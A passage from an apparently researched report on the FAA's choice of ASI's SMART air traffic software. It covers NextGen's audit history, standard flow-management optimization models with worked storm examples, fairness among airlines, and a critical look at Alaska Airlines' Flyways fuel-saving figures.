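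National Grid's May 2026 agreement with ASI is the furthest from aviation. Like the FAA, a grid operator has to match demand with capacity and account for the weather. But the FAA can hold a flight on the ground for an hour, while a utility has to supply electricity almost at the moment customers use it, unless it has batteries or can persuade factories to use less. Power also spreads over every available line according to physical laws, whereas an aircraft follows the route on its flight plan. ASI can probably reuse its methods for combining data and forecasting demand, but it would need new models of how the network behaves and new ways of choosing what to do.

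So the agreement is evidence that a large utility takes the idea seriously, but not yet that the idea works. Investors would learn much more from comparing ASI's forecasts with the utility's existing ones over a winter. Until a comparison like that is public, the case for a single product that serves every industry rests mostly on aviation and similar military tasks.

### What auditors found about NextGen

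The FAA's last attempt to transform air traffic control was the Next Generation Air Transportation System, or NextGen. It began in 2003, and the Transportation Department published the plan in December 2004. The program was supposed to replace radar with satellite tracking, move conversations between controllers and pilots to digital messages, and add advanced automation, according to FLYING's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push*. The FAA closed the NextGen office on 31 December 2025, according to its *NextGen Final Report 2025*.

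By the end of 2024, NextGen had delivered about 16 percent of its expected benefits, according to a 2025 memorandum from the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG). Shepardson (2025) reported the finding for Reuters in *FAA ‘NextGen’ US air traffic reform effort faces lengthy delays, over budget*. DOT OIG wrote the memorandum to summarize the themes of its many earlier audits as the NextGen office prepared to close. It concluded overall that the FAA had delivered a "delayed, over budget, and less transformational NextGen than originally planned."

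The 16 percent figure is low partly because some benefits are still to come. A system finished in 2024 can go on saving fuel until 2040. The FAA made a similar argument in its defense, telling the auditors that it still expected $36 billion to $63 billion in benefits by 2040 from the $15 billion it had spent, as AIN (2025) reported. If the 16 percent refers to that total, NextGen had produced between $6 billion and $10 billion in benefits by the end of 2024, which is less than it had cost.

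The defense is also weaker than it looks, because the FAA had earlier promised far more and far sooner. It once projected $161 billion in benefits by 2030. DOT OIG called this overly optimistic and questioned how the FAA valued the time passengers would save, according to FLYING's *DOT’s Inspector General Questions FAA’s Assumptions on Next Gen*. AIN's *DOT Inspector General Report Faults FAA NextGen Progress* (2024) recounts that a later FAA report to Congress projected $100 billion by 2030, even though the FAA had already acknowledged that this was out of reach.

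| FAA projection | Benefits | Expected by |
|---|---|---|
| Early figure that DOT OIG questioned | $161 billion | 2030 |
| Report to Congress | $100 billion | 2030 |
| Reply to the 2025 memorandum | $36 billion to $63 billion | 2040 |

The last projection is between 22 and 39 percent of the first one, and it allows ten more years. Costs are harder to compare because the $15 billion is what the FAA had spent, while AVweb's *NextGen Program Falls Significantly Short Report Finds* gives an estimated investment of $36 billion, apparently for the wider effort. Dividing the FAA's benefits by $15 billion gives a very different answer from dividing them by $36 billion.

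DOT OIG had also studied why the benefits shrank, comparing current expectations with the first projections in work that Congress ordered in 2018. Since 2006, DOT OIG and others had found problems that led to delays and to "lower usage of new capabilities." The lower usage matters for ASI because it means the FAA sometimes installed a working system and still got little from it.

In November 2023, GAO compared the FAA's management of NextGen with nine leading practices for running a large program. The FAA fully or substantially met four of them, such as keeping a database of lessons learned, and GAO thought it should follow the other five more closely. GAO also found that the FAA had beaten its deadline for digital messages at airport towers but missed the one for en route flights. The first en route services were due at 20 facilities by September 2021, and eight of them were still incomplete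 in August 2023. The FAA had also postponed software that improves the spacing and order of flights, the part of NextGen closest to SMART. It blamed much of the delay on COVID-19, which had interrupted testing and training.

For its 2024 report on aging systems, GAO reviewed the FAA's inventory and the agency's own assessment of each system, then examined selected replacement projects. The count of 51 unsustainable systems therefore comes from the FAA's assessments. GAO later told Congress that nine of its recommendations to the FAA from these two reports and related work were still open.

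None of these audits examined ASI, but they show what tends to happen when the FAA tries to change how it manages traffic, whichever company writes the software. House Democrats asked GAO to review SMART in October 2026, and that work has not yet produced results.

### How ASI's case compares

The clearest difference is that ASI had a working product before the FAA chose it, while NextGen's planners had to wait for much of their technology to be invented. ASI's airline customers could have stopped paying years ago if its forecasts were poor. Bernard Asare, who wrote the 2025 letter and now runs ASI's civil aviation business, said the company had put nearly $100 million of its own money into the platform (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Picks ASI For Air Traffic Management Software*).

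ASI sometimes overstates this experience. It says Flyways already manages more than 40 percent of US air traffic, according to Daleo (2026) in *FAA Reportedly Snubs Palantir, Thales for AI-Based Air Traffic Management*. ASI's airline customers could plausibly operate that share of flights, but Flyways only advises their dispatchers. A more useful number would be the share of those flights on which a dispatcher accepted a changed route and the change saved time.

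SMART is also easier to install than much of NextGen because it needs no new equipment on aircraft. NextGen's digital messages only work with aircraft equipped to receive them, so the FAA depended on airlines to pay for that equipment. This difference is probably the main reason SMART could reach all 22 en route centers within about two months of its first use, while eight facilities still lacked NextGen's digital messages almost two years after the deadline.

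Fast installation does not guarantee use, however. The FAA once told Congress that all major NextGen systems would be in place by 2025, and DOT OIG found that the agency meant each system would be working in at least one location. By that definition, a system can be "in place" even if managers open it once a shift and then go back to their spreadsheets. SMART would have a similar problem if nobody followed its recommendations. Traffic managers might distrust them, or an airline might refuse to move its own flight to make room for a competitor's.

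The FAA could guard against this by counting how many recommendations its staff and the airlines accept, and recording what happens to flights afterward. It could also publish, before each storm season, the delay level it expects without SMART. DOT OIG's complaint about passengers' time applies here too. If SMART saves two minutes on each of a million passenger trips, the total is more than 33,000 hours, which could be given a large dollar value. But few passengers would notice two minutes, and an airline can't record the saving in its accounts.

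The fixed price is another difference, since it makes ASI bear some of the risk of overruns. But it doesn't prevent NextGen's worst failing, which was delivering too little of what officials had promised. ASI could deliver all its software on schedule and within budget, and flights might still run as late as before.

The new program looks much like the old one in its schedule and funding requests. The FAA has promised to fully implement the core of its whole modernization effort by the end of 2028, and its requests to Congress rose from $20 billion to more than $50 billion within months. A smaller concern is that the first version of FMDS has to include features that the FAA planned for TFMS but never finished, so ASI is taking over part of a backlog as well as building something new.

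### What winning the contract proves

The award is good evidence that ASI is a credible supplier. FAA staff could examine 12 proposals that the public can't see, and they preferred a small company to two much larger ones. Officials who only wanted to avoid blame would have found Thales easier to defend. ASI's years of working with airlines were probably a large part of the reason the FAA chose it.

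The FAA's choice is much weaker evidence that SMART reduces delays. The agency chose in June and didn't begin validating the software until the fall, so it can't have based the decision on results from the national airspace. It compared the bidders with one another, and the best of 12 proposals may still do little for passengers. The FAA didn't compare SMART with a careful traffic manager using a modernized FMDS without it, which would have been a harder test than the comparison with Palantir or Thales.

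Later orders will be more informative than the original award because the FAA will place them after seeing how the software performs. Another $100 million committed after a summer of thunderstorms would be stronger evidence of the software's value than the $875.95 million ceiling is now. But even that order might not reflect the value of SMART's forecasts, because the same contract covers the replacement for TFMS, which the FAA needs whether or not the forecasts are any good. The agency could pay ASI for years to keep the Command Center's data flowing while its traffic managers ignored SMART's advice. To tell which product the FAA was paying for, outsiders would need a separate account of spending on SMART, along with its effect on delays.

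## How software predicts congestion and chooses which flights to change

SMART can reduce delays only if it forecasts congestion correctly and proposes changes to the right flights. ASI has not published how its software does either. But researchers have worked on the same problem since Amedeo Odoni of MIT first described it mathematically in 1987, so the general calculation and its weak points are well known.

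### From flight plans to overloads

The software first forecasts each flight's path and timing. For the flight from Seattle to Boston, it takes the route the airline has filed, or the airline's usual route if it hasn't filed one yet. It then uses the winds and the expected takeoff time to estimate when the aircraft will enter each sector, a block of airspace that one controller or a small team handles. If the aircraft spends 15 extra minutes taxiing in Seattle, it will enter every sector about 15 minutes late.

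Older forecasting systems mostly assume that a flight will follow its filed plan or a historical route. *Predicting Aircraft Trajectories* (2018) explained that pilots and dispatchers avoid storms, so fewer flights enter a stormy sector than planned, and managers who rely on the plans may impose unnecessary restrictions. Software can instead learn from past flights how airlines depart from their usual routes. In a European project, *Machine learning for aircraft trajectory prediction*, a model that accounted for each airline's habits predicted routes with 89.6 percent accuracy, compared with 82.8 percent for PREDICT, the existing European tool.

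Next, the software counts the demand in each sector. *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (2026) counts how many aircraft enter in a given period, while *ASPaeroFlow* (2026) counts how many are inside at one moment. It is easy to convert one count to the other. If 60 aircraft enter every hour and each takes 12 minutes to cross, about 12 are inside at any time.

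Flights tend to run late together, which makes the count less certain. Suppose 50 flights are due in a sector between four and five o'clock, and each has an 80 percent chance of arriving in that hour. If their delays are independent, between 34 and 46 flights will nearly always arrive on time. But one closed runway at a large airport could make 25 of them late. *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization* (2025) criticizes a runway scheduling model for assuming independence, since delays at busy times are usually correlated.

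The software also needs a forecast of capacity. An airport's capacity depends mainly on open runways, wind and visibility. In a sector, the main limit is how many flights a controller can handle, according to *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* (2026). Capacity therefore depends on staffing as well as weather. If another qualified controller is available, a manager can split a busy sector in two. In a toy network from *ASPaeroFlow*, splitting one sector raised the total capacity from five aircraft to six.

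Even a perfect traffic count is only a rough measure of a controller's workload. Ten aircraft cruising on parallel tracks may need less attention than six climbing and descending across each other. *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (2025) estimated workload with a neural network that accounts for how aircraft in a sector relate to one another. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the number of instructions controllers gave and 0.74 with the traffic count, where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together. A limit of 30 flights an hour is therefore too strict for some mixes of traffic and too loose for others.

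The software then compares demand with capacity in each period and flags overloads. For each one, it can propose holding flights on the ground, agreeing on new departure times well in advance, or rerouting some flights. The best choice depends on how long the overload will last and how much spare capacity is nearby.

### A storm in one stretch of airspace

Suppose a stretch of airspace can take 60 flights an hour and 50 are scheduled to use it. A storm cuts its capacity to 30 for two hours. Each hour of the storm adds 20 flights to a backlog, which peaks at 40. Capacity then returns to 60, but new flights keep coming at 50 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by only 10 an hour and takes four hours to clear.

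| Time since the storm began | Backlog, no rerouting | Backlog, 10 flights an hour rerouted | Backlog, storm lasts only one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 hours | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 hours | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total delay | 120 aircraft-hours | 40 aircraft-hours | 30 aircraft-hours |

An aircraft-hour is one aircraft waiting for one hour. Without rerouting, the backlog averages 20 flights over the six hours, so the total delay is 20 × 6, or 120 aircraft-hours. The average delay for the 300 flights involved is 24 minutes. If they go through in their scheduled order, the longest wait is 48 minutes. Two-thirds of the delay comes after the storm has passed, when passengers may still be waiting at the gate.

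Rerouting 10 flights an hour during the storm, through airspace with room for them, cuts the delay to 40 aircraft-hours. Only 20 flights are rerouted, and each reroute saves the whole group four hours of waiting on average. If the detour adds 20 minutes, the 20 flights spend a total of less than seven extra hours in the air. Rerouting another 10 an hour would remove the remaining 40 aircraft-hours of delay, but each of those reroutes would save the group only two hours on average.

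Moving departure times can also help, especially to earlier ones. In the hour before the storm, the airspace has room for 10 more flights. If 10 flights due in the first hour of the storm go through an hour early, the total delay falls from 120 aircraft-hours to 70. But airlines can't ask passengers to turn up an hour early without plenty of notice, so the software would have to predict the storm well before the flights leave, when weather forecasts are less reliable.

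All these savings depend on whether the neighboring airspace has room for the extra flights. If the sector next door can take only five more an hour, sending 10 an hour through it creates a second backlog.

### When the storm ends early

If the same storm lasts one hour instead of two, the delay is only 30 aircraft-hours. Delay in this example rises with the square of the storm's length, because a longer storm builds a larger backlog that also takes longer to clear. A small error in the forecast length can therefore cause a large error in the predicted delay.

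Suppose managers expect a storm to last two hours and give every flight a fixed departure time to match. The storm clears after one hour, but the flights still wait a total of 120 aircraft-hours, 90 of them unnecessary.

Lifting the restrictions as soon as the sky clears may not help. If every waiting flight is an hour's flying time away, the first one released reaches the airspace two hours after the storm began. By then the 60 flights an hour in the original plan already fill the airspace. Managers could have used the empty places in the second hour only by correcting the forecast before the storm ended. Flights from nearby airports could still fill some of those places, which is a good reason to leave the longest flights out of a program when the forecast is doubtful.

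If managers make the opposite mistake and plan for two hours when the storm lasts three, 60 flights arrive in the third hour, when only 30 can get through. Controllers have to hold the other 30 in the air or divert them. Managers would surely notice and hold back any flights still on the ground, but it would be too late to do the same for flights that have already left.

### The standard optimization model

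A manager could work out the storm example on paper. The whole country is much harder, because a flight held for one sector arrives later in all the others on its route. The standard mathematical model is by Dimitris Bertsimas and Sarah Stock Patterson (1998), in *The Air Traffic Flow Management Problem with Enroute Capacities*. It divides the day into short periods, takes each flight's route as fixed and chooses when the flight enters each sector. Its decision variables have only two possible values:

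w(f, j, t) = 1 if flight f has entered sector j by period t, and 0 if it has not.

If a flight enters a sector in the third period, its values for the first five periods are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The model treats the airports at the two ends of the route in the same way as sectors. Its objective is to minimize the total cost of delay, which is

Σ [c(g) × g(f) + c(a) × a(f)],

where the sum covers all flights, g(f) is the time flight f waits on the ground, and a(f) is the extra time it spends in the air. The costs of a period of ground delay and a period of airborne delay are c(g) and c(a). The second is higher because of fuel, so the model prefers to hold flights at the gate.

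Each sector has a limit S(j, t) on the number of aircraft inside it at once. For every sector j and period t,

Σ [w(f, j, t) − w(f, j′, t)] ≤ S(j, t),

where j′ is the next sector on the flight's route. The expression in brackets equals 1 while the aircraft is in sector j and 0 before it enters or after it leaves, so the sum is the number of aircraft inside. Similar constraints limit how many flights can take off from and land at each airport. For departures from airport k, the sum of w(f, k, t) − w(f, k, t − 1) must not exceed the airport's departure capacity, because that difference equals 1 only in the period when the flight leaves.

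Other constraints keep the plan physically possible. A flight must have enough time to fly from one sector to the next, and an aircraft can't start its next flight until it has landed and the crew has had time to prepare it. The model can therefore account for how a morning flight's late arrival would delay the same aircraft's afternoon flight.

The problem's size makes it difficult to solve. With 25,000 flights, 10 sectors on each route and 20 possible periods for each entry, it would involve 5 million yes-or-no choices. Bertsimas and Stock Patterson proved that the problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method can solve every large case quickly. A computer can solve it far more easily if the variables may take any value between 0 and 1, and their model's constraints are so tight that the answers often come out as whole numbers anyway. Later models also choose routes,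 usually from several options for each flight.

For the two-hour storm, the model would put all 120 aircraft-hours of delay on the ground. But it treats the capacity S(j, t) as known, and nobody knows at noon exactly how a storm will affect capacity at five.

### Planning for uncertain weather

Stochastic models use several capacity scenarios, each with a probability, instead of a single forecast. For flights that leave before anyone knows how the weather will turn out, the model calculates the one set of departure times with the lowest average cost over all the scenarios.

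Suppose the storm from the earlier example may last one hour or two, every flight is an hour away, and an hour of circling costs as much as two hours on the ground. If managers plan for a short storm and it turns out to be long, the flights wait 30 aircraft-hours on the ground and 90 in the air, which costs as much as 210 aircraft-hours on the ground. The table gives the cost of each fixed plan in aircraft-hours of ground delay.

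| | Storm lasts one hour | Storm lasts two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for one hour | 30 | 210 |
| Plan for two hours | 120 | 120 |

If the storm has a 60 percent chance of ending after one hour, the short plan costs 102 on average and the long plan costs 120. The short plan is better whenever that chance is above 50 percent.

More elaborate models let managers revise the plan as the weather changes. If the storm hasn't cleared after an hour, managers using the short plan could hold every flight still on the ground until the airborne queue was gone. The cost of a wrong guess would then fall from 210 to about 143, and the short plan would be better even if the chance of a short storm were only a little above 20 percent. Frequent updates can therefore be valuable even when they don't improve the first forecast, because they let managers be less cautious at the start.

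The probabilities may also be wrong. Software trained on mild summers, for example, may underestimate how long storms last in a severe one. *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a deep learning model and a more cautious planner. The planner considers every set of probabilities within a chosen distance of the forecast and picks the plan with the best worst-case result.

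In the storm example, managers might think the 60 percent figure could be off by 15 percentage points. In the worst case, the chance of a short storm is 45 percent and the short plan would lose an expected 129 aircraft-hours, so a cautious planner would choose the long plan. If 60 percent was right, the long plan would lose an expected 18 aircraft-hours more than the short one.

Wu and colleagues forecast arrival and departure capacity at 30 major US airports for the next 12 hours in 15-minute steps. They compared their cautious plans with an ordinary stochastic plan and with one that assumed fixed capacities. When the real capacities differed from the forecast, the cautious plans did 15.6 percent better than the stochastic ones in the best case. The comparison didn't include plans by human traffic managers.

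The training data also have a weakness that would affect any company's software, because airports record how many flights they handled but not how many they could have handled. Wu and colleagues had to guess when an airport was full. They counted a period as full if traffic was in the airport's top 10 percent, if the airport handled no more than 80 percent of scheduled flights, or if at least two flights were late and the average delay was 15 minutes or more. They acknowledge that they chose some of these thresholds by judgment and didn't test how much the choice mattered.

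The second rule could easily give the software wrong capacity figures. Suppose 40 flights are due in Boston and a storm in Chicago holds up 10 of them. Boston lands the other 30, which is 75 percent, and the rule records its capacity as 30 even though its runways could have taken all 40. Software trained on such cases would underestimate Boston's capacity, and managers who followed it would hold flights unnecessarily.

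### Restrictions that interfere with each other

Traffic managers usually choose a place, a period, a group of flights and a maximum rate, and an algorithm then gives each flight its slot. The 1998 model instead sets each flight's delay directly. *Regulation Zero 2* (Hoang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that planning software should follow the managers' procedure. Replacing the whole procedure would mean retraining staff, certifying new systems and wasting much of what managers have learned.

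Choosing restrictions is hard because they affect one another. Hoang and colleagues give the example of storms over central Europe, when flow managers in Munich, Vienna and Zurich may each restrict traffic to protect their own sectors. One restriction can then send flights into airspace where another is meant to reduce traffic. In Europe, a flight under several restrictions gets the longest of the delays. If one sector requires a 10-minute delay and another requires 25 minutes, the flight leaves 25 minutes late and reaches the first sector 15 minutes after its slot. That slot may go unused, and the sector is busier than planned when the flight arrives.

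Regulation Zero 2 adds restrictions one at a time. It picks an overloaded sector, tries a restriction and recalculates every flight's timing before looking for the next problem. It tests many such sequences and spends most of its time on the promising ones. This search method comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go.

Hoang and colleagues tested it on simulated days from the summer peak of 2023 in Europe, each with 20,000 to 25,000 flights. It improved the overall result considerably more than two general-purpose search methods that adjust individual flights, and it disturbed less of the network. They also found that interference between restrictions could eliminate up to half of the potential benefit. SMART's recommendations can therefore work much worse together than individually, and a traffic manager who checks each one separately might approve all of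 them and still create a new overload.

The FAA would face the same issue when managers accept some recommendations and refuse others. If SMART proposes rerouting ten flights into another sector and delaying five others to make room for them, accepting only the reroutes would overload that sector. The software therefore has to recalculate after every refusal.

### Which airline waits

In the storm example, the total delay is 120 aircraft-hours whichever flights wait, as long as no place goes unused. A model that only minimizes total delay may therefore share the delay unfairly, and could assign all 120 hours to one airline.

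US ground delay programs assign landing slots with an algorithm called Ration-by-Schedule. If bad weather cuts an airport's landings from one every two minutes to one every four, the algorithm gives out the reduced number of slots in the order in which the flights were originally due.

| Flight | Scheduled landing | Slot | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline A, first flight | 4:00 | 4:00 | 0 minutes |
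| Airline B | 4:02 | 4:04 | 2 minutes |
| Airline A, second flight | 4:04 | 4:08 | 4 minutes |
| Airline C | 4:06 | 4:12 | 6 minutes |
| Airline A, third flight | 4:08 | 4:16 | 8 minutes |

Using the original schedule gives airlines a reason to report delays honestly. If the order depended on the latest estimates, an airline that reported a late flight could lose its place and have to wait again.

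Airlines can also swap slots among their own flights. If Airline A's third flight is full of connecting passengers, the airline can give it the 4:08 slot and land the second flight at 4:16. The airline's total delay is still 12 minutes, but fewer passengers miss their connections. Airlines B and C aren't affected. The FAA doesn't need to know how much each flight is worth, which airlines prefer to keep from their competitors.

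This method is harder to apply when flights cross several crowded sectors. A flight that passes through two of them takes a place in both, so holding it may free room for two other flights. An efficient plan will therefore tend to delay such flights more often, and an airline whose routes cross the busiest airspace will have more delays than its competitors. Modelers can limit this by using a penalty that rises faster than the length of the delay. If the penalty is the square of the delay in minutes, holding one flight for 60 minutes adds 3,600, while holding two flights for 30 minutes each adds 1,800 in total. The model then spreads the delay more evenly, but the total delay is somewhat higher.

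*Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) measured a similar trade-off. Its method reduced overloads by delaying departures by a total of about 19,100 to 19,300 minutes a day. An extra step cut the delay without making any sector more crowded, but spread the remaining delay less equally across sectors. The Gini index, which is 0 when every sector has the same delay and close to 1 when one sector has nearly all of it, rose from about 0.58 to 0.75. A simple first-come, first-served rule was almost as unequal, at about 0.71. These figures compare sectors, and a plan that treats sectors equally can still be unfair to an airline.

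Rerouting can also be unfair to individual airlines. In the storm example, 20 flights burn extra fuel so that other flights can save 80 aircraft-hours. If all 20 belong to one airline, it pays for fuel that benefits other airlines. Some researchers would compensate it with credits to spend on a better slot another day. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (2026) proposes reallocating slots through auctions that use such credits. Airlines could then show which flights matter most to them without exchanging money. But a large airline has more flights to trade than a small one, so the rules for distributing the first credits would be contentious.

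SMART needs a rule for choosing which flights to change, because it proposes new times and routes before a ground delay program begins. The FAA's fact sheet and June announcement describe a shared view that the agency and the airlines can agree on, but neither explains whose flights must change when they disagree.

### Testing a plan in simulation

Researchers can simulate the same stormy day many times and change only the plan, which is impossible with real traffic because no two storms are alike. This lets them compare two algorithms under the same conditions, check whether a plan stays within capacity and measure how long the software takes to produce it. They can also safely test rare events, such as several large airports losing capacity at once.

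The result is only as good as the simulation's assumptions. If the same trajectory model produces both the forecast and the simulated flights, every forecast will look perfect. The simulation also assumes that airlines accept new routes immediately. Real airlines may refuse them, and only trials with people can measure how often that happens.

Past traffic data can mislead the software because they already include the effects of managers' decisions. Suppose 50 flights an hour are scheduled through a sector that can take only 30 in a storm. On similar days in the past, managers sent enough flights elsewhere that only 28 an hour went through. Software trained on those days may treat storms as a sign of light traffic, forecast 28 flights and recommend no changes. If managers follow that advice, all 50 flights will enter the sector, 20 more than it can take.

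Developers can avoid this mistake by using the plans that airlines filed before any restrictions, but they have no record of what would have happened if everyone had flown those plans. For the same reason, a correct warning can look like a false alarm. If the software predicts an overload and managers prevent it, the day's traffic count will be below the limit.

### What ASI has published

ASI has described what its software does but not how it does it. Its fullest description is of PRESCIENCE, its product for traffic managers and airline operations centers. ASI's *Air Traffic Management* page says that PRESCIENCE simulates traffic and weather, predicts where demand will exceed capacity and recommends a combination of measures. Managers can simulate a measure's effect before choosing it. These functions match the steps in the academic models, and simulating measures beforehand is a sensible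 response to the interference that Hoang and colleagues found.

According to a post that Bernard Asare of ASI co-wrote for AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, the software combines more than 150 live data streams, including FAA feeds and several weather forecasts. It uses AI models to predict taxi times and how traffic will move around storms, and it updates its advice every few minutes. SMART uses 200 data streams, according to the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*. More data can help, but the number of streams doesn't measure accuracy, and each added stream can fail or contradict the others.

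According to the AWS post, ASI can predict conditions 8 to 12 hours ahead. That is close to the 12 hours that Wu and colleagues chose and long enough to plan in the morning for an afternoon storm, but much shorter than the weeks and months in the FAA's announcement.

FAA head Bryan Bedford said in April that all three finalists had built "true digital twins" of the airspace, *Get SMART FAA picks ASI for predictive air traffic management* reported. A digital twin is a detailed simulation continually updated with live data. The term doesn't specify how accurate the simulation is, and having one didn't set ASI apart, since Palantir and Thales had one too.

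Anything more about ASI's methods is inference. Its software must contain some model of flight paths to count future traffic. It must also have some way of comparing combinations of measures, which could be an optimization model like the one from 1998, a search like Regulation Zero 2, or a list of rules that ASI tests in simulation. The descriptions fit all three. They also leave out how the software weighs ground delay against airborne delay, and whether it plans for several possible storms or only the most likely one. In the storm example, that last choice alone could change the cost from 120 to 210.

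The only accuracy figure is in Air Space Intelligence's *Case Study*, which claims that PRESCIENCE predicted traffic demand 22 percent more accurately than older systems. The company's news list dates the claim to January 2025, well before the FAA contract. The case study doesn't define accuracy or identify the older systems, the period or the sectors it compared.

How ASI defines its 22 percent figure matters because the same improvement can be expressed as very different numbers. In the European project, accuracy rose from 82.8 to 89.6 percent, which is a gain of 6.8 percentage points, an 8 percent improvement in accuracy, or a 40 percent reduction in errors. ASI's figure could be any of these measures. If it means that the average error fell by 22 percent, a forecast that used to be wrong by 10 flights would now be wrong by about eight. That would be useful, though a manager might not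 notice it on most days.

A more useful test would measure the errors at two, six and 12 hours ahead, with separate results for stormy days, and count both missed overloads and false alarms. It would also have to cover capacity, since ASI's claim is only about demand. In the storm example, the demand forecast was exactly right, and all 90 wasted aircraft-hours came from a wrong capacity forecast.

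## Trials of machine advice with dispatchers and controllers

Alaska Airlines has published more results from ASI's software than any other customer. Its dispatchers tried Flyways for six months in 2020 and still use it, so figures exist for both how often they took its advice and what the advice saved.

### Alaska's results from 2020 to 2026

During the trial, Flyways found a way to save miles and fuel on 64 percent of mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32 percent of its recommendations, according to the announcement in World Airline News (2021). If each of those flights got one recommendation, about one mainline flight in five took a route Flyways suggested.

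The suggested routes were on average about 5.3 minutes faster than those human dispatchers drew up, according to Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans*. Alaska put the total saving at 480,000 gallons of fuel. Fortune reported that the trial covered only a small fraction of the airline's normal schedule, but did not give the number of flights. A Boeing 737 burns about 13 gallons a minute in cruise, so cutting 5.3 minutes saves about 70 gallons. As a rough estimate, the trial would therefore have changed around 7,000 flights, or 38 a day.

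| Period | Flights with a suggested improvement | Suggestions accepted | Fuel saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month trial, 2020 | 64% | 32% | 480,000 gallons |
| 2023, as reported in 2024 | 55% (four-year average) | 23% | More than 1.2 million gallons |
| As reported in August 2026 | No figure | No figure | About 1 million gallons a year |

The 55 percent and the 1.2 million gallons come from Alaska Airlines. The 23 percent comes from a November 2024 summary by Best of AI, a news aggregator. By these figures, acceptance was lower than in the trial, and the share of flights that changed route fell from about one in five to one in eight. This is probably because the skies were unusually empty in 2020. Once traffic recovered, an unusual route was more likely to conflict with other aircraft or be refused by the FAA.

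Alaska supplied all of these numbers. It had helped develop the software and committed to a license before publishing any of them. The 4,600 tons of carbon dioxide it reported from the trial is the fuel saving multiplied by the emissions from a gallon of jet fuel, so its carbon figures aren't separate evidence.

One of the newest figures looks wrong. Rose reported in August 2026 that Alaska says it saves roughly a million gallons a year and "tens of thousands of hours in the air." At 13 gallons a minute, a million gallons is less than 1,300 hours of flying. Even five years of such savings would be only about 6,400 hours, so the two figures can't cover the same flights and be calculated the same way.

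Alaska burned 750 million gallons of fuel a year before the pandemic, according to Fortune, and the 2023 saving is 0.16 percent of that. Alaska now operates roughly 1,500 flights a day, so saving a million gallons a year averages less than two gallons a flight, or about eight seconds of cruising.

At a hypothetical $2.50 a gallon, saving 1.2 million gallons would be worth $3 million, which is also the most Alaska would sensibly pay ASI each year for the fuel benefit alone. An airline with five times the savings could justify $15 million, a small sum beside a $3 billion valuation. Airlines may value better punctuality more than the fuel savings, but the published punctuality figures are much less precise.

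Alaska also reported fuel savings of 3 to 5 percent on flights longer than four hours. A four-hour flight burns about 3,100 gallons, so the saving would be 95 to 155 gallons per flight, and 20 to 35 such flights a day would account for the entire 2023 saving. Alaska probably has more long flights than that, so the percentage most likely applies only to flights on which a dispatcher accepted a new route.

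Delta and United both use Flyways but have published no comparable results. They have also agreed to develop a rival kind of tool with NASA, which suggests alternative departure routes. That tool saved more than 24,000 pounds of fuel (about 3,600 gallons) at two Dallas airports in 2022. Because it handled departures from only one city, comparing this figure with the one for Alaska's whole network is little help in judging which software is better.

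### Why accepted routes can overstate the benefit

The 5.3-minute saving applies to routes that Flyways suggested. Of every 100 flights in the trial, 64 had a possible improvement and about 20 changed route. If those 20 saved 5.3 minutes each, the average saving across all 100 was about 1.1 minutes, which is the more useful number for anyone deciding whether to buy the software.

Even the saving on an accepted route may be too high, because it depends on an estimate of how long the flight would have taken on the route the dispatcher would otherwise have planned. Controllers often give pilots shortcuts in the air, so a flight on the old route might have landed earlier than planned.

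A program that searches many options and picks the best-looking one will also tend to overestimate the savings if they are calculated from forecasts rather than from flight times after landing. If ten alternative routes all take exactly as long as the standard one, but the software's estimate for each has an independent random error of about three minutes, the route that looks best will appear to save 4.6 minutes on average. The effect is smaller when the errors are correlated, as they would be if the software misjudged a wind that affects all ten routes.

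Alaska could measure the benefit much more convincingly by hiding Flyways' suggestions on a random half of its flights and comparing flying times across all flights in the two halves, whether or not the dispatcher accepted a suggestion. If flight times typically vary by ten minutes around the plan, about 1,600 flights in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-minute difference. Alaska flies that many in little more than two days, but the test would have to run for months to cover different kinds of weather.

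### One airline's gain and everyone else's

Some of the savings from Flyways don't disadvantage other airlines. When a flight moves to an altitude or track with a better tailwind, the wind is just as strong for the next aircraft. But a flight that moves to avoid congestion may take a place that another flight needed.

Suppose a route is so busy that aircraft can pass a certain point only once a minute, and an Alaska flight saves five minutes by joining it. If 12 flights follow before the next gap, each arrives a minute later. Three flights behind the Alaska aircraft on its old route may each gain a minute. Those three and the Alaska flight would then save eight minutes in total while the other 12 flights lose 12, so Alaska would record a success even though the airlines as a group lost four minutes.

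Alaska Airlines says in *Alaska dispatchers and Silicon Valley are revolutionizing more efficient, sustainable ways* that the software recommends routes that "optimize our overall network, not just one flight," meaning Alaska's own network. Competition for airspace could grow as more airlines use similar software. If a stretch of airspace has room for five more flights and three airlines each send five toward it, 15 flights will compete for those five places.

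SMART should do better here than separate airline tools, since the FAA can plan for all the flights at once. But that also makes Alaska's fuel savings a poor guide to SMART's. A good part of Alaska's savings may come from wind, which has little to do with congestion, and the rest may include delay that moved to other airlines. The dispatchers' years of voluntary use are more relevant. Bret Peyton, who manages Alaska's network operations, told Rose that it took a while to persuade the dispatchers, but that they accepted it fairly quickly after seeing results.

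### When controllers get their own solutions back

Acceptance rates like Alaska's are hard to interpret, because a dispatcher may turn down a good route or accept a poor one. Researchers have more control in a simulator. Most of their experiments concern separation. They can put two aircraft on course to pass too close together, offer the controller a solution and see how the controller responds.

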